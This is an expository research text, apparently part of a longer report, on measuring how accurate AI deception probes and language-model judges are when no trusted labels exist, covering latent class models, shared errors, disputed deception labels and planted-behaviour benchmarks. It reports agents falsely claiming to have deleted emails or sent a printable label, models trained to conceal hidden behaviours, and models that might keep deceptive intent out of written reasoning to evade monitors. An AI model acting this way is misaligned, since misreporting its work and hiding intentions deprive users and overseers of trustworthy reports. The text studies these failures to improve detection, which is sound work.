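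## Estimating accuracy with no trusted labels

If nobody reads the transcripts, the researchers have only the probe's flags and the judge's labels. The table of flags against labels has four counts, which add up to a known total, so only three are free to vary. But there are five unknowns: the deception rate, and the sensitivity and specificity of both the probe and the judge. Many combinations of error rates would therefore produce the same table. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that a second group of cases can supply the missing information.

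### Two tests in two groups

Suppose the company has another 10,000 transcripts, in which users ask about tasks that the model failed to finish, and 40% of these answers are deceptive. The probe and the judge both have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in each group, and their errors are unrelated. The researchers see only these counts:

| | Ordinary transcripts | Unfinished tasks |
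|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 832.5 | 3,255 |
| Only the probe positive | 517.5 | 645 |
| Only the judge positive | 517.5 | 645 |
| Both negative | 8,132.5 | 5,455 |

There are now six free counts and six unknowns, because the new group adds three counts but only one unknown, its own deception rate.

The probe flags 13.5% of the ordinary transcripts and 39% of the others. If its error rates are the same in both groups, this increase of 0.255 must come from the second group's higher deception rate, and it equals the probe's Youden's J times D, the difference between the two deception rates. The share of transcripts that the judge labels deceptive also increases by 0.255.

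Next, we measure how much more often the two tests are both positive than they would be by chance:

C = P(both positive) − P(probe positive) × P(judge positive)

If the errors are unrelated, C equals the probe's J times the judge's J times θ(1 − θ), where θ is the group's deception rate. It is 0.0650 for the ordinary transcripts and 0.1734 for the others. Dividing each by 0.255 × 0.255 cancels the two Js and leaves R = θ(1 − θ)/D², which is 1.00 in the first group and 2.67 in the second. These two ratios determine D:

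D = 1 / √[(1 + R₂ − R₁)² + 4R₁] = 0.30

The probe's J is therefore 0.255 / 0.30, or 0.85. The deception rate among ordinary transcripts is [1 − (1 + R₂ − R₁) × D] / 2, or 10%. The probe's false-alarm rate is 0.135 − 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.05, and its sensitivity is 0.05 + 0.85 = 0.90. Nobody has read a single transcript. (There is also a mirror-image solution that swaps "deceptive" and "honest" throughout. Researchers exclude it by assuming that the tests are better than guessing.)

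### What happens when a premise fails

The method assumes that the deception rates differ between the groups, that each test has the same error rates in both groups, and that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

If the deception rates were equal, the second group would only repeat the information in the first. A small difference would add little information. With rates of 10% and 12%, the share of transcripts the probe flags would differ by 1.7 percentage points between the groups, and that difference would have a standard error of 0.5 points even with 10,000 transcripts in each group.

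Violations of the other two premises give these results:

| What is really the case | Probe's estimated sensitivity | Probe's estimated specificity | Estimated deception rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All premises hold | 0.90 | 0.95 | 10% and 40% |
| Judge's specificity is only 0.90 on unfinished tasks | 0.82 | 0.95 | 11% and 44% |
| Shared errors at half the maximum covariance | 0.95 | 0.98 | 12% and 39% |
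| Probe and judge make identical mistakes | 1 | 1 | 13.5% and 39% |

In the second row, the probe's estimated sensitivity falls by 8 points, although only the judge has changed. In the third, the probe's estimated error rates are about half the true ones. With the same shared errors, the classical correction gave an impossible result, which would at least have alerted the researchers to a problem. Here the estimate of 0.95 looks reasonable, and the fit doesn't reveal the problem either, because six unknowns can reproduce six counts exactly.

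Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, tried the method on classifiers whose true error rates they knew. They trained each classifier on different columns of the data to keep the errors independent. In one experiment, the classifiers used census records from 1994 to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the two groups were women and men:

| | True rate | Estimated rate |
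|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, false alarms | 0.058 | 0.008 |
| Logistic regression, misses | 0.554 | 0.392 |
| Random forest, false alarms | 0.094 | 0.010 |
| Random forest, misses | 0.477 | 0.207 |

None of the four 95% intervals contained the true rate. All the estimates were too low, as we would expect if the classifiers shared errors. Some people probably earn much more or less than their circumstances suggest, so classifiers may misjudge them whichever columns they use. The error rates may also have differed between women and men. In a second experiment, on breast tumours, the intervals contained all four error rates but missed the share of malignant tumours in both groups.

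Slote and Lee say that a goodness-of-fit test can easily check for independence. But with two tests and two groups, the model has no degrees of freedom left for that test.

### Three or more tests in one group

A second judge can take the place of the second group. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of results, which give seven free counts, as many as there are unknowns (the deception rate and two error rates for each test). Statisticians call this a *latent class model* because it treats the true status as an unobserved (latent) class and infers it from how the tests agree.

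If C₁₂, C₁₃ and C₂₃ are the values of C for the three pairs of tests, the J of the first test satisfies

J₁² × θ(1 − θ) = C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃

A test gets a high J if its agreement with the other two tests is high relative to their agreement with each other. The deception rate comes from the joint pattern of all three results, as Hanada and Futami (2026) explain in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*.

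Hui and Walter's method has the same structure, with group membership as the third test. Requiring equal error rates in both groups is therefore another independence assumption. Once we know that an answer is deceptive, knowing its group must not help us predict whether the judge gets it right.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a general method in 1979 that works with any number of raters and categories. It starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates against that guess. It then uses these rates to recalculate how probable each label is, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the current estimates are a deception rate of 10% and the usual error rates for the probe and both judges. If the probe and one judge call an answer deceptive and the other judge calls it honest, the odds that it is deceptive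 are

(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.10 / 0.95) = 3.8

which is a probability of 79%. The procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so researchers usually run it from many starting points.

### More unknowns than counts

To allow for shared errors, we can add covariances to the model, but each one is another unknown. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, give the basic rule that a model of K tests can't have more than 2ᴷ − 1 unknowns. Each pair of tests needs two covariances, one for deceptive answers and one for honest ones:

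| Tests | Free counts | Unknowns if all errors are unrelated | Unknowns if every pair may share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

With five tests, there are as many free counts as unknowns, but this doesn't guarantee a unique solution. For example, if the probe and the judge can share errors, three groups of transcripts provide nine free counts for nine unknowns, yet the error rates remain undetermined. Every group is a mixture of deceptive and honest answers, so its frequencies lie on a straight line between those of an entirely deceptive group and those of an entirely honest one. More groups locate the line more precisely but don't determine its endpoints, which give the error rates. Hui and Walter could find the endpoints because they assumed the tests' errors were unrelated, so the tests would agree only by chance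 in a group where every answer had the same true status.

A probe and two judges can produce the same difficulty in a single group. Suppose the judges share errors at half the maximum covariance, while the probe's errors are unrelated to theirs. A model that assumes independence reproduces all eight counts exactly, with these estimates:

| | True sensitivity and specificity | Estimates assuming independence |
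|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.72 and 0.94 |
| Each judge | 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.98 |

Because the judges agree so often, the model estimates that they are very accurate and counts many of the probe's correct results as errors. If the probe had instead learned the first judge's mistakes, and the second judge made unrelated errors, the estimated sensitivity would be 0.95 for the probe and 0.72 for the second judge. The model would fit the counts exactly in that case too.

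In 2004 Paul Albert and Lori Dodd showed that models with different dependence structures can fit the same data about equally well and still give different accuracy estimates. In 2007 Margaret Pepe and Holly Janes derived explicit formulas for estimating the accuracy of three tests and pointed out that the formulas have no basis when the tests' errors are related. Pepe and Janes concluded that researchers need to justify their assumptions about dependence from knowledge of how the tests work.

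Data on melioidosis, a bacterial infection, show how much the assumption about shared errors can matter. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed the results of a culture and four antibody tests on 320 patients in Thailand. Culture's estimated sensitivity was 61% if all errors were unrelated, 60% if the antibody tests shared errors only among infected patients, 74% if they shared errors only among uninfected patients, and 67% if they shared errors in both groups. The last model predicted the data best, but the other two with shared errors did almost as well. The intervals overlapped, so the data don't settle which figure is right.

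### Do dependence terms solve the problem?

One reply to these criticisms is that a latent class model with a wrong assumption may still be better than treating an imperfect test as perfect. Keddie and colleagues found this in simulations with 500 patients, four related antibody tests and an independent culture. When the antibody tests shared errors among infected patients, the model that assumed independence produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 8% of the time for culture's specificity, but about 95% of the time for the antibody tests' specificity. When the analysis treated culture as perfect, the intervals for both never contained the true values. A model with the correct dependence term did well on both.

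Knowing how the tests work can help in choosing which terms to include. Asselineau and colleagues studied five tests for campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, on 623 stool samples. Three of the tests detect the bacterium's antigens, so they might make the same mistakes. A model that assumed the tests' errors were unrelated predicted that 34 samples would be positive on all five tests, but 41 were. A model that allowed the three antigen tests to share errors predicted 40. It was also the only one of the three main models that the overall fit tests did not reject, although it came close to rejection.

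Prior information can also reduce the number of unknowns. In the melioidosis analysis, Keddie and colleagues followed the original study in fixing culture's specificity at 100%. No judge has a comparable guarantee, but a sample of human labels could give a plausible range for a judge's error rates. If the counts don't determine a unique solution, the answer will depend on that range no matter how many transcripts the judge labels.

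The usual checks for which tests share errors can pick out the wrong pair. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, of which only the first two shared errors, and only among diseased patients. They fitted a model that assumed no shared errors to 504,000 datasets and looked for pairs of tests whose agreement it predicted badly. The most common check flagged the correct pair 12% of the time and wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests 65% of the time. With larger samples, it flagged that wrong pair 80% of the time.

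This happens because the model can fit the high agreement between the related tests by overestimating their accuracy. In one scenario, the related pair agreed on 87% of patients and the fitted model predicted 86%. That fit required distorting other estimates, so the model predicted 79% agreement for the unrelated pair when the actual figure was 82%, and the checks flagged the wrong pair. The checks worked well in some scenarios where the two unrelated tests were much more accurate than the related ones, but the estimates there were nearly unbiased anyway. Across all scenarios, the model typically overestimated the related tests' sensitivity by about 0.09, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 18% of the time.

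Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible kind of model in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, using simulated data based on real studies. When they specified which tests were related, the model was much less biased than one that assumed independence, and the bias generally shrank as the sample grew. But in data modelled on childhood tuberculosis, even the correct model still overestimated one test's sensitivity by 0.07 on average with 2,000 patients.

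They also tried including a dependence term for every pair of tests, with priors that pull the unnecessary terms towards zero. This worked about as well as knowing the correct pairs when tests shared errors only among diseased patients. But when tests also shared errors among healthy patients, the calculation converged for only 78% of the datasets overall, and for about half of those with 5,000 patients. Shared errors among healthy patients are the more relevant case for a rare behaviour like deception, because false alarms on honest answers cause most of the harm.

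### Repeated answers from one judge

Having a language model label the same transcript ten times may not provide ten separate tests. In the 2026 version of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez collected 52,500 judgments from seven models to find out how much information the repetitions add. The models judged whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, repeating each item ten times under each of three prompts.

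On the balanced half of the benchmark, where about half the answers were correct, two judgments of the same item had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.93 among items with the same true status. Ten judgments were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, by the formula for effective votes. For a model with a correlation of 0.885, even an unlimited number of judgments would be equivalent to only 1.13 independent ones.

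A latent class model that ignores this correlation gives very misleading results. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of incorrect answers. If its repeated judgments were independent, it would accept a typical incorrect answer about two times out of ten. In practice it tends to accept some incorrect answers nearly every time and others hardly ever. Most votes are therefore unanimous, so the model estimates that the judge rarely errs. Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model in 42 settings, and it underestimated the total error rate (misses plus false acceptances) in all of them. None of its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the true value.

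Their alternative, the *beta-binomial* model, gives each item its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution that can be bell-shaped, skewed or U-shaped. Because this adds one unknown, the correlation, the model needs at least five judgments per item for its solution to be almost always unique. On the balanced half, its intervals for the false-acceptance rate contained the true value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were 0.53 wide on average, about twelve times as wide as the simpler model's.

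The new model also depends on the beta distribution being approximately right, because a consistent mistake looks the same as a correct answer in repeated judgments alone. Even in simulations where the distribution was exactly right, the model underestimated the error rate when correlation was strong. With ten judgments per item and a true total error rate of 0.25, the average estimate was 0.15 at a correlation of 0.75 and 0.06 at a correlation of 0.90.

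Tests made by giving the same model different prompts are also likely to share errors. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a version of Dawid and Skene's method to estimate, from judges' verdicts, how often one model's text was better than another's. On three of the paper's six datasets, the six judges were two older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, with three prompts each. Without human labels, the method's estimate was more accurate than the one from the judges' raw verdicts on one of these datasets, equally accurate on another and less accurate on the third. On the other three datasets, which used different judges, the method improved two estimates and worsened one.

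### Using the probe's score to form the groups

Hui and Walter's method needs two groups with different deception rates, and a probe's score can provide them. Hanada and Futami divide cases into those with low and high scores, then use two annotators as the tests. They do this to check a predictor's *calibration*, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance of being deceptive should be deceptive. The word has a different meaning in "calibration set".

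One method is to estimate the annotators' error rates and use them to correct the labels. In one experiment, classifiers that predicted income gave probabilities that were off by 6.6 percentage points on average. Adjusting the probabilities to match the average of the noisy labels increased this error to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to match the corrected labels reduced it to 0.8. The annotators were simulated to make independent errors, so the method's assumptions were guaranteed to hold.

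They also tried a set of images that three people had each labelled, where the assumptions were not guaranteed to hold. Adjusting the predictions to the average of the people's labels made them score better against those labels but worse against the dataset's original ones. Adjusting them to the corrected labels had the opposite effect. This is encouraging, though people sorting pictures into animals and vehicles may share fewer mistakes than language models looking for deception.

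For the deception probe, the weak point would be the assumption that an annotator's error rates don't depend on the probe's score. If a judge and the probe both mistake role-play for deception, many of the honest answers with high scores will be role-plays, so the judge will wrongly label honest answers as deceptive more often when their scores are high.

### What disagreement alone can prove

Some conclusions don't require independent errors. If the probe and the judge disagree on 1,035 transcripts, they must have made at least 1,035 errors between them, because one of them is wrong each time. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this reasoning to build an alarm. For every possible number of cases with each true label, a program checks whether all the judges could meet a required accuracy. If they never could, at least one judge falls short, though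 the alarm doesn't identify which.

Suppose one judge labels 1,350 of 10,000 transcripts deceptive and another labels 4,000 deceptive, and both must be right on at least 90% of the deceptive transcripts and 90% of the honest ones. The first judge can meet this requirement only if at most 1,500 transcripts are deceptive, because it must label at least 90% of those deceptive. The second needs at least 3,334 deceptive transcripts, because with fewer it would mislabel more than 10% of the honest ones. The number of deceptive transcripts can't be in both ranges, so at least one judge fails the requirement.

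Corrada-Emmanuel's example doesn't work, however. Two graders each choose the better of two chatbot answers, or declare a tie, for 25 pairs. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the graders can't both be right more than half the time on each of the three verdicts. But the published counts allow an answer key with 6 wins for the first chatbot, 14 for the second and 5 ties. One grader would then be right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, and the other on 4, 14 and 3, which is more than half in every case. The logic of the alarm is still sound, but it relies on disagreement, so it can't detect mistakes that all the judges share.

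### Meeting the premises with a probe and two judges

Groups of transcripts with different deception rates are fairly easy to find, but it is harder to find groups in which the judges make errors at the same rates. Using a different model's answers as the second group is risky, because a judge's error rates can vary a lot between models, as they did on Fiedler's biology questions. Giving one model the same tasks with and without a reason to hide failure would be safer, because the transcripts would otherwise be similar. Even then, the model's lies might be harder to spot when it has a reason to hide failure.

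Researchers can give the judges different evidence to keep their errors as unrelated as possible. One judge could compare the model's claims with a log of its actions, while another reads only the conversation. Role-play might mislead the second judge, but the first could see that the model had reported its actions correctly. The probe's training labels would have to come from another source, such as a rule that checks whether a task succeeded. Choosing judges from different companies protects much less, because their language models still share many errors. Different evidence doesn't guarantee independent errors either, as Slote and Lee's separate columns showed. An ambiguous answer could mislead both judges and the probe.

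Using both judges and both groups lets the researchers drop the assumption that the judges' errors are unrelated to each other. Three tests (the probe and the two judges) in two groups provide 14 free counts, and a model with unrelated errors has only eight unknowns. The researchers can therefore add two covariances for errors that the judges share while keeping a unique solution, apart from the mirror image. They must still assume that the probe's errors are unrelated to the judges' and that all the error rates are the same in both groups.

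A few trusted labels can replace some of these assumptions. Zhang and Martinez gave their model the true labels for 10% of the items in the 35 settings where the judge did better than guessing. This reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. They chose the labelled items to match the true proportions, which a team without labels couldn't do, so a random sample would help somewhat less.

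## Disputed labels and planted answers

Some of a judge's mistakes are easy to establish. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting a single email, then told the user that it had deleted every eligible thread. A judge that labels this report honest has misread the log. A label is harder to check when a model plays a secret agent at a user's request and lies to another character. Two careful readers could disagree about whether this is deception, even after rereading the full transcript.

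The corrections for a judge's errors assume that each transcript has a true status, which the judge sometimes gets wrong. That is fair for the emails, but for the secret agent there may be no true status until somebody decides what "deception" includes. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a label records the property it is named after.

### Diseases without a settled definition

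Medicine has the same problem with sepsis. From the early 1990s, doctors diagnosed it when a patient with an infection had at least two of four signs of inflammation, such as a fever and a fast heartbeat. In 2016 an international group redefined it as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. A patient with pneumonia, a fever and a fast heartbeat but healthy organs has sepsis only under the old definition. A blood test for sepsis therefore has a separate sensitivity under each definition, and neither is an inaccurate estimate of the other.

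A latent class model can't settle such a dispute, because it infers whatever hidden status best explains how the tests agree. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 transcripts contain a false claim. The language model is deceiving the user in 600 of these and is honestly mistaken in the other 400. In another 200 transcripts, it deceives the user by omission, without making a false claim. A probe and two judges each detect false claims with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and their errors are unrelated.

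The latent class model fits these data perfectly. It estimates a prevalence of 10% and correctly estimates all three tests' error rates for false claims. But if the researchers call the hidden class "deception", they get the probe's error rates wrong. The probe flags 540 of the 600 deceptive falsehoods and about 10 of the 200 omissions, so its sensitivity to deception is 550 / 800, or 0.69. Its specificity is 0.91, because it also flags most of the honest mistakes. With a different mix of tests, the class might not match any proposed definition.

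### Why a deception label needs a theory of the model

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labels needed to test a detector for the most dangerous kind of deception. In this kind, which they call *strategic deception*, a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. The test requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

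Such a label depends on what the model believes and what it wants, since a false statement could also be a mistake. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. An agent's beliefs, goals and actions are related, so we can often work out one from the other two. For example, we know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer some of its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only talks, so we cannot observe it acting on a belief that it denies.

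Intent to deceive is harder to infer when the behaviour could be a habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining opens the door. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably has a similar habit, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is acting on a guess about what the opponent will think. To tell a habit from an attempt to deceive, researchers have to change what the target of the behaviour seems to believe and check whether the behaviour changes too.

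Role-play can also make a label disputable. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility, and the president asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, which MASK counts as dishonest. But it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it what job the writer of such prompts most likely had, it often answered AI safety researcher. If the model took the prompt as a writing exercise, it may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

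A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then called itself Qwen and was very hard to persuade otherwise. After MASK prompts, though, telling the model that it could stop role-playing nearly always made it call itself Gemini again. Gemini also gave up the Qwen persona more easily when the prompt was worded "Pretend you are Qwen", so a general tendency to follow system prompts doesn't fully explain the result.

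Smith and colleagues think the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case its false claim was not a lie. The evidence is suggestive, but a determined liar would also stick to its story under questioning, which they acknowledge is a problem with interrogation in general. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the label is uncertain than that Gemini was sincere.

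They leave open the possibility that deception can be detected. A detector trained on simple cases might also work on strategic deception, but without reliable examples nobody could test whether it did.

### Labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Smith and colleagues consider the label "deceptive" generally unambiguous when a model writes that it intends to mislead the user. They also consider such labels sound for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing down a plan. They object to treating a transcript as honest just because its reasoning contains no such plan.

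Suppose 1,000 answers are strategically deceptive, and the model states its intention in its written reasoning for 600 of them. A probe detects 95% of those 600 but only 20% of the other 400. If the labels come from the written reasoning, only the 600 count as deceptive, and the probe's measured sensitivity is 0.95. Its true sensitivity is (570 + 80) / 1,000, or 0.65. The probe may be responding to words about deceiving people, and the labels depend on the same words, which would explain why the probe misses most of the cases that the labels miss.

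The gap could grow as models improve. A model might learn to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, write them in code, or reason without words. Researchers would then have the fewest labels for the models they are most worried about.

### What builders of lie detectors can reply

One reply is to detect lies, meaning statements the model believes to be false, instead of strategic deception. Lies are easier to elicit, and identifying them doesn't require knowing what the model wants, but it does require knowing what the model believes, so role-play and changed beliefs remain problems.

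Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive if, judged against a log, it materially misleads the user about the task or what the agent did, regardless of intent. An agent that admits its failure does not count as deceptive. Their judge may label an omission as concealment only if the agent already knew the missing fact. If the agent runs code at one turn, it can know the result only from the next turn onwards.

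This makes most labels checkable, and it catches reports that would harm a user whatever caused them. One agent that couldn't forward a return label wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had sent the printable label. But a careless agent that reports success without checking also counts as deceptive. A probe that does well on these labels may be useful for monitoring everyday work, but doing well on them doesn't show that it would catch a model planning to deceive its developers.

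Another reply is to divide deception into kinds. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though some of that improvement must come from choosing probes on the test data. On one part of MASK, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while a probe trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. If one word covers several behaviours, a team can make its labels clearer by naming the behaviour it wants to detect.

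Smith and colleagues are most hopeful about agents that act in complex environments, because an agent's actions can contradict what it tells the user. They also suggest experiments to rule out role-play and to track how a model's beliefs change between prompts. None of this guarantees good labels, since behaviour that looks deceptive in realistic tasks often has several possible explanations.

### When more than one label is reasonable

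Even if researchers agree on a target, their instructions may leave some cases undecided. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies *rating indeterminacy*, in which a single rater may consider several labels correct for the same item. It arises when the rater lacks context or when the definition of a property, such as toxicity, is incomplete. Most evaluations still make the rater choose one label.

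Forcing raters to pick one label loses information that adding raters can't recover. Suppose 35% of raters call an answer deceptive and 65% call it honest. This split could arise because 35% think only "deceptive" is reasonable and 65% think only "honest" is. It could also arise if 20% accept only "deceptive", 50% accept only "honest", and 30% accept both and pick at random. In the second case, half of the raters consider "deceptive" a reasonable label. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying opinions can be recovered from forced choices only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels fit.

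Disputed labels affect any attempt to measure a judge's error rates. In the transcript example, the judge labels 450 honest answers deceptive. Suppose all 450 are role-play, where both labels are reasonable, and the human annotators happened to choose "honest". The judge then hasn't misread any of them, but its measured specificity is still 0.95. A correction based on that figure would give the probe's accuracy only under the annotators' choice.

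In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by the researchers' own method, which asks raters for every label they consider reasonable. In an example from an earlier version of the study, Mistral Small was the best of eight judges on a toxicity task but ranked second to last when scored against forced choices. These results depend partly on assumptions, because the human datasets contained only forced choices and the researchers had to simulate how often people would also have accepted the other label.

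They recommend adding an option such as "maybe", with a clear rule for using it, or collecting every reasonable label. If raters have already made forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating on a small subset recovers much of the lost information, and 100 items were enough in their experiments.

Someone testing a probe can then report its accuracy under both readings. Suppose the probe flags 225 of the 450 role-play transcripts. If these transcripts count as honest, its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95, as before. If they count as deceptive, its sensitivity is 1,125 / 1,450, or 0.78, and its specificity is 0.97. Labelling more transcripts would not remove the difference between the two sensitivities, so a user of the probe has to decide which one applies.

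### Published explanations as the answer key

Explanations of how a model works can be just as open to dispute. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that explains *circuits*, the parts of a model that together carry out a task. Many of these parts are *attention heads*, which move information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In one task, the model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", and it has to predict "Mary".

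The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, receives a list of the parts in a circuit. For each part, it proposes three to five hypotheses, runs experiments and revises its ideas until it settles on an explanation. The researchers compared its explanations with those human researchers had published for six tasks. GPT-5, acting as judge, matched each of the agent's explanations to a published description, and the match counted as correct if that description was of the same part.

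The agent did fairly well by this measure, though it rarely reproduced the published account in full. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one go, did about as well.

Some of the disagreements were not clearly the agent's fault. A published study had described one head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. This is a strong tendency, since a text offers many other tokens to attend to, but the name would lead most readers to expect a higher figure. Whether the agent made an error depends on how often a head must attend most to the previous token to deserve the label.

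Agreement with the published explanation can also mislead, because an agent that recites it from memory gets full marks even if it repeats any mistakes. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the circuit for the Mary and John task, it listed heads and their roles without running any experiments, but it never mentioned recognising the task during the agent's runs. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

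To test how much the systems relied on memory, the researchers mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. Accuracy changed little until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then dropped sharply, so memory alone can't explain the performance. It may still have contributed, because a model might stop giving a remembered answer once the data clearly contradict it. Accuracy could have held up under moderate noise either because the model remembered the answer or because it could still detect the pattern.

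### Testing explanations by swapping parts

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They first swap the weights that determine where each head attends, then, in a separate test, the weights that determine what it passes on. After each swap, they measure how much the model's next-token probabilities have changed, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when nothing has changed. The distance between the heads is the average of the two results.

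The agent sorts heads into groups with a shared function, so each head should be closer to its own group than to any other. The *silhouette score* measures this:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3 scores 0.33. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own.

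| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on all five tasks, so the measure evidently reflects something that human researchers also noticed. Runs of the agent with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree more with the published groups, except on Pythia-160M, where there was almost no relation. But the score tests only the grouping. An agent that grouped the right heads but described their function wrongly would score just as high, so the descriptions still need a separate test. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

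### Putting the answer in beforehand

Researchers can avoid arguing about the right answer by building it into the model or the data. The most complete way is to construct a network that computes a known function. Tracr, which DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a network built like a language model. An explanation of that network is right if it matches the program. But compiled weights are much tidier than those of a trained model.

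Synthetic data offer a similar guarantee for features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. Some directions are active only when a more general one is, as "dog" would require "animal". The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on these activations and compare each of its units with the true direction it matches best.

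None of the designs they tested recovered the true features perfectly. The *Matryoshka* design, which encourages general concepts to occupy the first units, recovered them best but reproduced the activations poorly. *Matching Pursuit* reproduced the activations well without learning the true features. On real language models, where nobody knows the true features, researchers could easily mistake good reproduction for success. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same synthetic data to check whether the benchmark scores that researchers use on real models rise and fall with an autoencoder's known quality.

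The synthetic features are linear directions by construction, which is what sparse autoencoders are designed to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement. A design that fails under these favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds could still fail there.

A third option is to train a language model to have a known behaviour, which makes it what researchers call a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of these from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it. They then trained all of them not to admit to it, either by imitating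 answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or by a method that also penalised admissions.

An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to each model and finally made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity, such as sparse autoencoders, had mixed effects:

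| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change in success with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Imitation | about 0 |
| Documents | Penalties | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Penalties | −3.8 points |

A team that tested only the models in the first row would have concluded that looking inside a model helps. The tools sometimes made the agent do worse because it followed their false leads instead of asking its own questions.

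### What planting does and does not secure

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know at least one thing that a good method should find. If the investigator never mentions flattery in a model trained to flatter, it has missed something real, regardless of a judge's verdict.

Evaluations with planted behaviours often still rely on a judge. In AuditBench, a language model decides whether any of the investigator's ten guesses describes the planted behaviour. Another scores the trained models' responses to check that the planting worked. The base model may also have quirks that nobody planted, and if the investigator finds one, its guess counts as wrong.

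Training a model to show a behaviour also determines what the model does, but not how or why. Two models can follow the same rule through different internal steps. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that fine-tuning a model to say false things may produce a reflex rather than deception. Researchers can try to plant a false belief with made-up documents, but they have to test whether the model believes it using the same uncertain methods as for any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they remove some of the evidence that the planting worked.

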